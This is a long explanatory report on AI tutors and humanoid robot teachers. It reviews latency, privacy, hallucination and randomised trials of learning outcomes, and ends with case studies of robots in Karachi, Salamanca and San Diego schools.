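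The delay often comes mainly from producing the voice or the talking face, rather than from the language model. For the lecture avatar in *ALIVE* (2025), the published times add up to between 6 and 12 seconds, about half of it for drawing the face. The virtual tutor in *ELEVATE* (2026) took about five seconds on average, mostly to produce the voice.

People usually answer one another in less than a second. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pause starts to feel unnatural after two seconds and can disrupt a conversation after four. In the paper's experiment, 54 adults talked to virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Asked which character they liked least, 33 people picked one of the slowest and 9 picked one of the fastest. Saying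 "Hmm, let's see" with a thoughtful gesture made the slower characters seem quicker, but did not significantly improve ratings of their competence. A loading icon with a sound did not significantly help.

There is less evidence for children, but it supports the same conclusion. An early version of the robot in *ELLA* took about ten seconds to reply, and children talked over it or lost interest. Two seconds is therefore a sensible target for a classroom robot, with four as the limit. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that tolerance for delay depends on the task and on whether people can see that the system is working, so these thresholds are not fixed. A pupil may well wait longer for help with a faulty circuit than for a reply to a greeting.

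### On the robot or over the internet

A language model can run on a computer in the robot or school, or the robot can send each prompt to an online service. To run locally, the model has to fit in the computer's memory:

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The G1's language model has about 4 billion, so at two bytes each it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues measured about 8.4. If developers store each parameter in half a byte, the model needs about 2 gigabytes, but its quality usually drops somewhat. ELLA's 120-billion-parameter model would need 60 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary school laptop has.

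An online service can use a much larger model, which usually gives better answers. But a school won't necessarily get a better tutor by buying a bigger computer. CourseChat runs on two machines with about 128 gigabytes of memory each, which could hold a much larger model than its 8-billion-parameter one. Shapiro and Lindemann tried several larger models and found many of them too slow for a class. Another model corrected some errors but introduced new ones, so they kept the small one. They did not compare its answers with those of Copilot or Gemini, which students could already use, so nobody knows how much quality the university gave up for privacy.

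An online model can respond quickly. The social robot in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) took 1.35 seconds on average to reply, including 0.76 seconds for the online service. But the longest delay was 4.88 seconds, and slow replies led people and the robot to talk at the same time.

Internet connections also fail. Even though Andrea used a cable, the online model timed out 50 times in six days, or about once in every 90 requests. A crowded school Wi-Fi network could easily be less reliable, as the teachers with ABii robots found, and Karachi's Miss Aini also relies on Wi-Fi. A local model would keep working when the internet went down.

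The strongest argument for a local model is privacy, because pupils' words don't have to leave the school. But local software can still store them, as the system planned for Salamanca would have done. Andrea's computer saved no sound or video, but it logged the text of more than 4,500 requests. When a supplier calls its product a closed system, a school needs to ask what the system stores, for how long, and who can read it. Some robots also process only part of a conversation locally. Andrea recognised speech and produced its voice on a small computer in a travel bag, but sent the text of every question to ChatGPT.

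### Invented answers

Language models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A pupil who has to ask what an Arduino board is will probably not notice a mistake in the answer.

Retrieval reduces the risk by giving the model the relevant passage, so it depends less on what it learned in training. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) recommends it for technical subjects, where a wrong formula can spoil an entire explanation. But the search can miss the right passage, or the software can reject a useful one as irrelevant. Speech recognition errors make this more likely, since a search for "our dino board" may find nothing. Even with the right passage, the model can misstate it, and Shapiro and Lindemann note that a wrong explanation can come with a genuine textbook citation. Adding more of the textbook to the prompt does not reliably fix this, as they cite experiments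 in which models often made poorer use of information in the middle of a long text.

Measuring the remaining errors is hard. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested ways to repair unsupported claims in 916 answers, using other language models to judge the results. After one kind of repair, one judge still found fault with 65.2% of the answers, and another found fault with 97.7% of the same answers. A school should not expect rates this high, because the first judge had faulted about 94% of the answers before the repair. But since automated judges can disagree this much, a supplier's claim that its robot "rarely hallucinates" is worth little unless people have checked a good sample of its answers.

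Software can also be designed to give no answer instead of a guess. If CourseChat finds no passage above a minimum relevance score, it may search the rest of the course, and if that fails too, it reports that it lacks evidence. Setting the minimum too high makes the tutor turn away questions that the textbook covers, while setting it too low lets weak passages through. The rule does not stop the model from misinterpreting a good passage.

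Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", as Salamanca's superintendent said Realbotix had done. They typically collect questions that the model answers wrongly and train it further on examples where the correct reply is "I don't know". They can also use a scoring system that penalises a wrong answer more heavily than that reply. The model becomes more likely to decline questions like those in its training, but it does not look anything up. It may still answer an unfamiliar question wrongly without expressing any doubt, or decline an easy one that it would have got right.

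A school could test the robot by asking it a hundred questions, half of them outside the curriculum, and counting both the invented answers and the needless refusals. If the school counted only invented answers, a robot that said "I don't know" every time would get a perfect score.

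## What trials show about learning from AI tutors and talking robots

Far more pupils have studied with an AI tutor on a screen than with a talking robot, so the evidence on screen tutors is much better. In the strongest trials, researchers assign pupils or whole classes to the tutor at random, then test everyone without AI. The unaided test is essential because a score earned with the tutor's help measures what the pupil and the software can do together.

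Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 trials of this kind, most of them with university students. The average effect size was 0.19, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move a pupil from the middle of a group to just ahead of 57% of it. Structured tutoring by people has an effect of about 0.29. Results varied widely between the trials, with a gain of 0.86 in one and a loss of 0.19 in another, in ordinary school maths.

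### Answers and hints

The trial that found a loss took place at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports on nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. The trial had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils did practice problems and then took a test without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the same language model but gave hints that teachers had helped to design.

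During practice, pupils using the GPT Base chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and pupils using the GPT Tutor chatbot solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. But on the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The 17% is a relative difference, equal to roughly 5 marks out of 100.

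Bastani and colleagues attribute this result to pupils using GPT Base as a "crutch". Pupils learn from a practice problem by working out the steps and finding their mistakes. If the chatbot supplies the steps, they get correct answers but skip the work that the test will require. *What's Old Is New* (Duchi, Hartog and Sun, 2026) describes the same problem in Stanford's courses, where students can now get higher homework scores without learning more.

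The same pupil may use a chatbot both for explanations and for quick answers. For *The AI tutor in pocket*, Tahir (2026) interviewed Zohan Ali, a Class 9 pupil in Pakistan who could not follow the derivation of the third equation of motion. He asked a chatbot to explain it as a private tutor would, and the line-by-line algebra helped him see the logic. But he admitted he was tempted to use AI just to get answers when several assignments were due the next morning.

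Contractor and Reyes put this trade-off into a simple model of a student who reads about a topic and writes an essay on it:

$$K = (\theta_r + \tau)\,r + \theta_w\,w$$

*K* is the knowledge the student gains, and *r* and *w* are the effort spent on reading and writing. The two θs measure how much each unit of that effort teaches, and τ is what an AI tutor adds by explaining things. The student weighs the value of knowledge and a good essay against the effort. If AI writes the essay, the student has less reason to read or write, because neither will improve the essay.

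With every other quantity in the model set to 1, a student without AI gains 5 units of knowledge. If the tutor makes reading 50% more productive, a student who still writes the essay gains 7.5 units, but one who lets AI write it gains only 3.25. Reading would have to become twice as productive for the second student to learn as much as one without AI. These numbers only illustrate how the same tutor can help one student and harm another.

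In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use ChatGPT did better by 0.28 on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they were ahead by 0.21, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it do the work handed in better essays than the students without AI, but had no such advantage when they wrote another essay without help a week later.

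So an ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Lottery tickets for correct test answers also gave the undergraduates a good reason to learn, whereas a teenager with homework due soon has a stronger reason to copy.

Hints don't always solve the problem. Five trials in Contractor and Reyes's comparison tested both a freer and a more limited or guided way of using AI, and the results are mixed. The figures are effect sizes on an unaided test, compared with having no AI.

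| Trial | Freer use | Limited or guided use | What the limit or guidance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, school maths | −0.19 | −0.01 | Hints designed with teachers |
| Munich, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 | A tutor that helped in steps |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | 0.04 | −0.12 | Short written advice on using ChatGPT to learn |
| Berlin, economics | 0.34 | 0.13 | No AI for the first ten minutes |
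| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 0.09 | 0.86 | A framework for writing prompts |

Guidance helped a lot in one small trial and prevented harm in the Turkish one. In the other three trials, students with the limited or guided version did slightly worse, though these differences may be due to chance. The best argument for hints is that they protect pupils who would otherwise copy answers, but they don't reliably make a tutor more effective for pupils who already want to understand.

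This matters for the Salamanca district's promise that its robot would guide pupils instead of answering for them. According to PsyPost, the researchers had instructed GPT Base to act as a maths tutor, and its users still did worse. Such an instruction is easy to add to a robot's prompt but evidently not enough. GPT Tutor also had material from teachers who knew the problems.

### Tutors in ordinary schools

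Some of the best-known positive results have a comparison problem. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a trial of an after-school English programme with 759 secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria. Those who won places used Microsoft Copilot, a GPT-4 chatbot, in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, with teachers guiding them. The overall effect was 0.31, but this included knowledge of AI and digital skills that the programme had taught directly. The effect was 0.24 for English alone and 0.21 on the school's regular exam.

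Those are good results for six weeks. But pupils outside the programme had no after-school lessons, so its pupils also got 18 more hours of English. Some of the gain would probably have come from spending those hours with a teacher and no AI.

A Harvard physics trial made a much tougher comparison, between a specially built AI tutor and a well-taught class with plenty of student activity. Kestin and colleagues gave fewer than 200 undergraduates one lesson of each kind, in random order. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*. But the researchers tested students immediately after each lesson, and Harvard students working alone in their rooms are not much like a class of 14-year-olds.

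The most useful trial for a school is one in Sierra Leone, where the AI replaced part of the usual teaching instead of adding to it. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the eight-week trial, which involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes used Gemini's hint-giving mode in about half of their lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. The other classes had ordinary lessons, and their teachers had received the same training.

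The Gemini classes gained 0.26 more on a test that a separate company wrote and ran. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the real benefit could be tiny or very large. Google makes Gemini and ran the trial, which is a reason for some caution, although it had registered its analysis plan beforehand. It also reported the unwelcome result that stronger pupils benefited more. It estimated that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below would gain about 0.06.

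Google also analysed the conversations and found that 76.4% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2.1% gave direct solutions. A school could ask for the same figures for any robot that is said to make pupils think.

Results were much weaker in the longest trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The pupils were behind in maths and already had daily remedial sessions. Some grades used exercises from Khan Academy, an American nonprofit, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but withholds answers. The others continued their usual remedial work, often with different practice software. The grades using Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 more over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

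Almost all the pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested question. Chalkbeat reported that some pupils tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answer. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how much pupils used the tutor.

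In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses instead on 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That is a fair figure for pupils who stayed in the sessions, but it measures the effect of the whole programme, which was mostly practice.

Other American pupils used an AI reading tutor even less. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. One of the researchers told Chalkbeat for *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never came close to using the tutor enough to find out whether it worked.

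Low use of AI tutors is probably the best argument for a robot. Pupils who ignore a chat window may find it harder to ignore a life-sized figure that speaks to them, and children in the scripted-robot trials generally enjoyed robots. But use was high in Sierra Leone without a robot. 69% of pupils there reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for, because teachers built the tutor into the lesson. A district could try that first, and it would be much cheaper. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, so the $57,590 that Salamanca agreed to pay would have covered more than 3,800 pupils for a year, nearly three times as many as the district has.

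Hardly any of these trials show how long the learning lasts. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found especially little evidence from delayed tests, or on whether pupils could use what they had learned in new situations. Dropout is another weakness. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), English pupils revising for science exams with an AI tutor called Medly did better than others by 0.33, but 31% of those who took the first test never took the last one.

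### Trials in Pakistan and India

Very little evidence about AI tutors comes from Pakistan itself. *Exploring the integration of artificial intelligence in enhancing English speaking skills* describes a randomised trial with 50 ninth-grade girls at a public school in Punjab. The girls who practised with ChatGPT did better in both monologue and dialogue. But the researchers also used ChatGPT to help score the speaking, so these girls may have scored higher simply because they spoke the kind of English it had taught them. The result would have been far more convincing if human examiners had scored the girls without knowing which of them had used ChatGPT. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's effectiveness in enhancing argumentative writing*, Yasmin, Fatima and Irshad (2025) studied Pakistani secondary pupils' essays but did not assign the pupils at random.

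A much larger Pakistani trial gives AI to teachers. Asad and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted teaching in Pakistan*, registered a plan for 9,000 pupils in grades 2 to 5 in Quetta. A lottery would assign a third of them to a winter school, a third to the same winter school with AI helping teachers to plan and mark, and the rest to neither. Comparing the two winter schools would separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra lessons, which the Nigerian trial could not do. The plan also includes a test six months to a year later. Because only the teachers use the AI, the trial won't show what happens when children talk to one themselves.

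We may soon learn more from two large trials of pupils using Gemini in India. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the first, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, which involves about 4,150 maths pupils in 100 classes in Lucknow. Its lessons were due to end in February 2026. Google said in *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* that pupils were trying to understand the material in nearly three-quarters of conversations, but it has given no test scores. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered the second, a science trial with about 9,000 pupils in 240 classes, which is due to finish in February 2027. Both trials take place in a private school network, so the results may not apply to poorer government schools.

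A trial in government schools in Rajasthan comes closest to having a robot at the front of the room. Bhardwaj and Bhutoria (2026), in *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning*, had teachers use a custom version of ChatGPT on a classroom smartboard to revise maths and science. The chatbot produced explanations and questions at three levels of difficulty, and pupils never used it directly. The researchers have not yet posted results. Any results will need to be read with caution because seven of the 22 schools with the AI dropped out when their teachers had to work on the electoral roll, and the researchers registered the trial only after collecting the data.

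### Robots that run on a language model

There is far less evidence for robots. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) describes the test most like Salamanca's plan, which put a humanoid robot running on OpenAI's GPT into a normal school class to find out whether such an assistant was feasible. That is a sensible first step, but a robot can function well in a classroom without students learning more from it than they would from a laptop.

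*ELLA* tested a storytelling robot in homes, after interviews and workshops, but not with a class. Its case for a physical body rests on studies of earlier robots. One, like the trial in Kazakhstan, found no difference in learning but a preference for the robot. In another, preschool children gained more in storytelling and word recognition from two months with a robot than from a tablet programme. The second result is a good reason to run longer trials, although different programmes may explain part of the difference.

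Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing what pupils learn from the same language model on a robot and on a screen. Until someone does, the best guess is that pupils would learn about as much from a robot like Sally as from its software on a laptop, though the robot's body might make a small difference.

Pupils would also have to share the robot. If 30 pupils take turns with one robot in a 45-minute lesson, each gets a minute and a half, while 30 laptops could give everyone the whole lesson.

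### A trial that would isolate the body

To find out what the body adds, researchers could have some pupils talk to the robot and others to a version on a laptop screen with the same face, voice, language model and teaching material. Both groups should speak, since typing would also change the lesson. If the robot takes longer to reply because it has to move its face, the laptop should reply just as slowly. A third group should have ordinary lessons without AI to show whether the software helps at all, because the robot and laptop could get equal results if neither helped.

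The lessons should run for at least eight weeks, so that the novelty can fade. Pupils would take a test before the lessons, another at the end and a third two or three months later, all without AI. The markers should not know which pupils had the robot.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to fix the length of each session. A trial in which every session lasts 20 minutes measures how much pupils learn per minute, while one that lets pupils stop when they like also measures whether the robot keeps them working. Schools need to know both, so the trial could use fixed sessions for eight weeks, then offer voluntary ones for another two and count how many pupils come back.

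The number of pupils depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of pupils in each group and *d* is the effect size. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The scripted robots' average advantage over a screen was 0.20, which gives 392 pupils per group, or 784 across the robot and laptop groups. Allowing for a fifth of them to drop out raises the total to 980. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take four times as many pupils.

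A good test at the start reduces the number of pupils needed, because researchers can account for what pupils already knew. The planners in Lucknow expected earlier maths grades to explain 45% of the differences between pupils in the same class. On that assumption, about 540 pupils would be enough, and adding a no-AI group the same size as the others would bring the total to about 810.

These numbers apply if pupils have individual sessions and the lottery assigns each pupil separately. If whole classes get the robot, the trial must be much larger, since pupils in a class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. The required number grows by this factor:

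$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

*m* is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 30 pupils in a class and the Lucknow planners' figure of 0.18, the factor is 6.2, so the required sample rises from 784 pupils to nearly 4,900. Adjusting for earlier grades reduces that to about 3,100 pupils in just over 100 classes, before allowing for dropouts.

Individual sessions are more practical, though they would not test how well the robot works in a noisy class. If a robot gives 12 sessions a day and each pupil has two a week, it can teach 30 pupils. The 270 pupils in the robot group would need nine robots, which would cost about $520,000 at Salamanca's price. Three robots could teach them in three rounds.

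By this standard, even the Dutch trial of scripted robots was small. It had 194 children in four groups, enough to detect an effect size of about 0.5 but not 0.2, so its finding of no difference between robot and tablet rules out a large benefit from the robot's body but not a small one.

Salamanca was going to have both the robot and its on-screen version to compare, but very few pupils to use them. With 20 pupils in each group, the district could have reliably detected only an effect size of about 0.9 or larger.

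## Pakistan's own robot teachers since 2024

Children in Karachi were asking a robot teacher questions nearly two years before Sally was due to start in Salamanca. The robot, Miss Aini, belongs to Happy Palace School, a private school in Gulshan-e-Iqbal. The chain that runs the school dates from 1982 and has 35 campuses, according to BOL News' promotional article *Happy Palace Grammar Schools, Serving Residents of Karachi, through Quality Education*.

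### How the school got Miss Aini

The Express Tribune published the fullest account of the robot in November 2024. The project began that March and finished in August. The school formally appointed Miss Aini on 1 November. Hassan Siddiqui, the engineer who built the robot, said the work took seven months, slightly longer than those dates allow. He built it from scratch with wiring, fibreglass, plastic and synthetic hair from Karachi's markets.

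The school put the cost at more than PKR 300,000, about $1,100 at the time, or roughly 2% of what Salamanca agreed to pay. That figure probably leaves out much of Siddiqui's time. Spread over seven months, PKR 300,000 is about PKR 43,000 a month, which would hardly pay an engineer even if the parts were free. Another school probably could not buy a copy at that price.

Miss Aini was also cheap because its body could do little. It could not blink or gesture when it started work, and the school planned to add motion detectors and sensors later to make this possible. Saya, the Tokyo robot of 2009, could already change its expression. An ordinary market can supply the fibreglass and hair for a still figure, but a moving face or hand needs small motors and electronics to control them.

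The principal, Mrs Siddiqui, said that the school had hired the robot at a salary of PKR 100,000 a month. If paid, the salary would add up to more than the robot's reported cost within about four months. Nobody explained who received the money. It could be a running budget or a fee for the builder, or the salary may have been mentioned only for publicity.

She also said that Miss Aini relied entirely on Wi-Fi. She presumably meant that the robot's answers came from an online service, probably a language model, which the school did not name. In that case, the robot would stop answering whenever the connection failed, although the vice-principal, Sadaf Bhatti, praised it for never taking leave for holidays or bad weather. It would also send the children's questions outside the school. None of the Pakistani coverage mentioned privacy, even though the pupils were in class 5, usually about ten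 years old.

Bhatti described a more modest role for the robot than the headlines did. She said it taught seven subjects but was a helpful assistant that could not replace human teachers. Muhammad Asif Khan, the head of the school, said it was introduced to give pupils technological skills. WOW360, a Pakistani website, similarly linked the robot to the school's Future Skills Program, which has modules on robotics, financial literacy and life skills. If teaching such skills was the main purpose, any improvement in maths or science marks would have been secondary.

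### What reporters saw and what the school claimed

Shahzaib Akber of the European Pressphoto Agency photographed the robot at the school on 26 November 2024. Pupils told the television channel Express News that it answered promptly and made lessons fun, and that they often asked it questions in Urdu, English, Sindhi and French.

The pupils' accounts are reasonable evidence that Miss Aini could respond in several languages, but they do not show that its answers were right. The Express Tribune printed no example of a question and the robot's answer. The robot had been with the pupils for less than four weeks, so some of their enthusiasm was probably due to novelty.

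The school claimed that the robot could answer in more than 20 languages. This is plausible, because many online language models can write in that many languages without extra work by the robot's builder. Understanding a ten-year-old's spoken Sindhi is much harder, and nobody reported how often the robot misheard.

The least supported claim is that Miss Aini tracked each pupil's progress and adapted lessons to the pupil's speed. ARY News' *Pakistan's first female AI-powered teacher introduced in Karachi school* (2024) and the news site ProPakistani both stated this as fact. Only the photographer, Akber (2024), attributed it to school officials, in the caption to *PAKISTAN SCHOOLS TECHNOLOGY*.

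To track pupils' progress and adapt to it, the robot's software would have to identify which pupil was speaking, record that pupil's answers and use them to choose the next question or explanation. Nobody described Miss Aini doing any of this. It would be difficult for a robot that a whole class shared and that did not yet have its sensors, though pupils could have given their names or teachers could have typed in marks. Until the school shows a reporter one pupil's record, tracking and adapting are best treated as features that the school hoped to have.

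Readers who commented on the ProPakistani article mostly made fun of the robot's body. One took it for a mannequin from a clothes shop, and another thought the school should just use an ordinary computer with AI. A third liked how the robot encouraged pupils to ask questions. Anonymous comments are poor evidence about a robot, but the suggestion to use an ordinary computer is sensible. In the Dutch trial, a robot that could move its arms taught children no more English than a tablet did, so a robot that cannot blink seems unlikely to do better. A life-sized figure might still persuade a shy child to speak up. The school could test this by comparing which pupils ask questions with the robot and which ask them with a laptop.

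### Four spellings and several dates

The robot's name appears in reports as Aini, Ainee, Anny and Annie, and two of these appear in consecutive sentences of Akber's caption. All four are probably English spellings of the same name. The difference matters mainly when looking for later news, because a search for one spelling can easily miss the others.

Reports also differ on the starting date. The headline of Aaj News' 2 December video, *Karachi School's First AI Robot Teacher Starts Teaching* (2024), suggests that lessons had just begun. A report from April 2025 said that the school had introduced the robot "a year ago", when Siddiqui would still have been building it. The most credible date is 1 November, because it comes with a full timetable of the project and fits the first news reports, which appeared three weeks later.

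Mrs Siddiqui's claim that Miss Aini was Pakistan's first AI teacher is doubtful. Six months earlier, CW Pakistan's *Pakistan's First AI Teacher Hex-Man Debuts in Karachi* (2024) had given that title to Hex-Man, an AI system made by Abdul Qadir Silat, also of Karachi. The article did not mention a robot body or name a school that used Hex-Man, so Miss Aini may well have been the first *robot* teacher. ARY News called Miss Aini the first "female" one, which avoided the conflict, perhaps by accident.

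### Saha, and what became of both robots

In April 2025, Happy Palace announced another robot teacher, Saha, at the same campus. Kario (2025) reported in *Karachi school launches robotic teacher ‘Saha’*, for the television channel 24 News HD, that the school's own teachers had built Saha. The principal said Saha spoke several languages, which would make it easier to teach pupils and answer their questions.

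Kario's report did not include Saha's cost, subjects or software, or whether it could blink and gesture. It is therefore unclear whether the school had made the improvements it had planned for Miss Aini or had put similar software in another body. If the teachers did build Saha, they may have learned a good deal about robots, and the school would have depended less on an outside engineer for repairs.

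There seems to be no later news of either robot in English or Urdu. Both may still be in use, since newspapers rarely report that a school is carrying on as before, or both may have been put away. No report mentions a robot at the chain's other campuses. This is mild evidence that the school did not find the robots useful enough to copy, although a lack of money or parts could also explain it.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Miss Aini or Saha either, or any test scores, figures for how often pupils used the robots, or counts of wrong answers. A full trial would be too much to ask of one school, but teachers could write down a week of pupils' questions and the robot's replies, then mark the replies as they would homework.

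### Cobot's waiters

Schools in Pakistan can also get a locally made robot waiter from Cobot, a company in Multan. Its founder, the electrical engineer Syed Usama Aziz, said in August 2026 that Cobot was trying to supply robots to educational institutions and restaurants on trial and at subsidised rates. According to The Pioneer's *When robots begin serving more than just food in Pakistan's restaurants* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, a robot costs around PKR 420,000, and Aziz acknowledged that it was hard to persuade people to spend that much.

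The robots available at that price carry trays, and Cobot has them working in several restaurants in Karachi, Lahore and Multan. They have fibreglass bodies and run on batteries, and the user downloads an app for each task. Two of them, Rabia and Jojo, serve at a Karachi restaurant called The Sicilian. Agence France-Presse's *Robot waitresses bring sci-fi to Karachi* (2026), published in The Express Tribune, describes how they roll up to a table on wheels, introduce themselves in an electronic voice and tell diners what they can order. The diners or a human waiter then have to lift the food off the tray. Staff said the robots had brought in many more customers, but Aziz also founded the restaurant, so the staff are not an independent source.

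A robot can greet people and list dishes with a few recorded sentences, and neither report describes one of Cobot's robots understanding what a diner said. To turn the robot into a tutor, the company would have to add speech recognition, a language model and suitable course material, but a school could run all of these on a laptop instead. Aziz claimed only that schools could program the robots for "simple tasks". Carrying equipment between rooms would be a realistic task, and pupils in a robotics class could learn from programming the route.

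Aziz's next plans are also for restaurants, where Cobot is working on robots to pick up and serve food, and on cameras that will let a robot recognise customers and remember their last order. A tutor needs a similar memory to follow a pupil's progress. But a school would have to think carefully before letting a robot recognise children's faces, a feature that Salamanca's district chose to do without.

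Aziz has been building robots for about a decade, but progress has been slow. Arab News' *Young Pakistani turns bedroom into robotics lab to develop humanoid droids* (2021) dates his first serving robot to 2016 and its first restaurant job to 2017, while Aziz recently gave the year as 2018. He said the idea did not catch on and the robots' faults took years to fix. By 2021 he had spent two years on a 3D-printed humanoid that could pour a drink and whose fingers he could control one at a time. He planned to publish its design files online so that students and researchers in Pakistan could print their own, which might suit a school better than a finished robot waiter.

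Parts are a problem for other Pakistani builders too. Aziz uses mostly local ones but has had to import some electronics. The Express Tribune's *'Missing ecosystem' keeps Pakistan from building robots* (2026) reports that the founder of Robionix, another robotics company, was looking for robot parts from China. The problem would affect a robot with a moving face and hands far more than a talking figure like Miss Aini.

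No school seems to have announced that it has accepted Cobot's offer.

### Other robots in Pakistani education

Apart from Saha, no new robot seems to have made the news for teaching in a Pakistani school or university in 2025 or 2026. A university department could be using one in a laboratory without publicity.

The closest thing to a Pakistani study of classroom robots is several years older and concerns autistic children. Ahmad, Shahid and Tahir (2017), in *Towards the applicability of NAO robot for children with autism in Pakistan*, observed seven children with NAO, the robot from the Dutch trial. The children engaged with it through speech and behaviour. Five teachers and two parents welcomed the idea of NAO in schools, but had doubts about its lack of facial expressions, nose and lips, and wanted it to speak natural-sounding Urdu.

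The study included only seven children and did not test learning, so it provides little evidence about whether a robot can teach. The teachers' and parents' doubts are still useful to anyone designing a robot for Pakistani schools. Neither robot could make facial expressions, although Miss Aini has a humanlike face, which NAO lacks, and NAO can gesture. Urdu speech is probably the easier problem to solve now, and solving it would help a laptop tutor just as much.

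Some government school students have built a robot to help people who cannot speak or move easily. According to APP's *Government school students develop AI-powered robot for paralyzed individuals*, a July 2026 report from Rawalpindi, it interprets users' eye movements so that they can say what they need, and it can bring them medicine and food. The robot does not teach anyone, but the students must have learned some programming and electronics by building it. If a school mainly wants its pupils to gain technological skills, as Happy Palace's head said he did, having them build a simple robot is probably a better use of the money than having them ask a finished one questions.

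## The robots bought by schools in San Diego and Salamanca, 2025 to July 2026

American schools have paid far more for robots than Happy Palace did. Altus Schools, a network of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) in San Diego, spent $500,000 on two, so each cost more than 200 times as much as Miss Aini. Salamanca's school district chose a cheaper robot, Sally, at $57,590 including software. The San Diego robots have taken part in lessons, one of which a reporter watched. Salamanca paused its plan before Realbotix had finished Sally, so the evidence there consists of a contract, some interviews and many promises.

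### Two robots in San Diego

Both of Altus's robots are Amecas, made by the British company Engineered Arts, and both use ChatGPT to talk. Jakob McWhinney, the education reporter at the local news site Voice of San Diego, watched one at work and published an account on 24 June 2026. Ameca is 6 feet 2 inches tall, with a grey silicone face, purple lights pulsing under a transparent skull, and exposed motors that whirr in its shoulders and elbows. It is clearly a machine, whereas Kiguel of Realbotix has said he wants robots that are "indistinguishable from humans", according to Manno.

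Altus takes many pupils who have fallen behind at school, and a disproportionate number who are poor, homeless or disabled. Its pupils mostly work independently and visit a resource centre when they want one-to-one help. The robots are in these centres, so Ameca can talk to one or two pupils in a small room and does not have to handle a full class.

Marcelo said the robots arrived in 2025, while McWhinney wrote that Altus installed one of them in January 2026. Altus may have bought them in 2025 and set them up the next year. Cathryn Rambo, its dean of academic studies, told families that Altus was the first school in the world to research "physical AI as a teaching partner". Her claim is doubtful, because researchers had already put a GPT-powered humanoid in an ordinary school class, and Miss Aini had been answering questions in Karachi since 2024.

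The lesson McWhinney saw went badly. Two middle school pupils were studying the inventors behind drone technology and had picked Nikola Tesla, and Ameca was supposed to play him. A girl was halfway through asking who he was and when he lived when the robot interrupted to ask for her first question. It answered on her second try, but spoke so fast that the pupils had to ask for the same introduction three more times while they took notes. The pupils and the robot kept interrupting each other.

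Like ELLA, the storytelling robot, Ameca interrupted children, even though it cost about $250,000 and had only two pupils to listen to. Slowing Ameca's voice should be easier than stopping the interruptions.

Ameca's answer about Tesla was accurate enough. It gave the right dates and mentioned alternating current and wireless communication. It left out the radio-controlled boat he demonstrated in 1898, probably his closest connection to drones, but the girl had asked only what he was best known for. A page of text would have given the pupils the same facts and let them read at their own speed. Rambo reminded them to check whatever the robot told them. She admitted afterwards that the lesson was "clunky" and said she had not tried it before, so it may not be typical.

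McWhinney gave no figure for how often pupils use the robots or how many have done so, and Altus has no hard data on their results. Rambo hopes to see statistically meaningful gains, such as higher standardised test scores, but the trial has no set end date. To find such gains, Altus would have to record which pupils used a robot and for how long, and compare them with similar pupils who did not. A few short conversations are unlikely to noticeably change a pupil's score on a test of a whole year's work.

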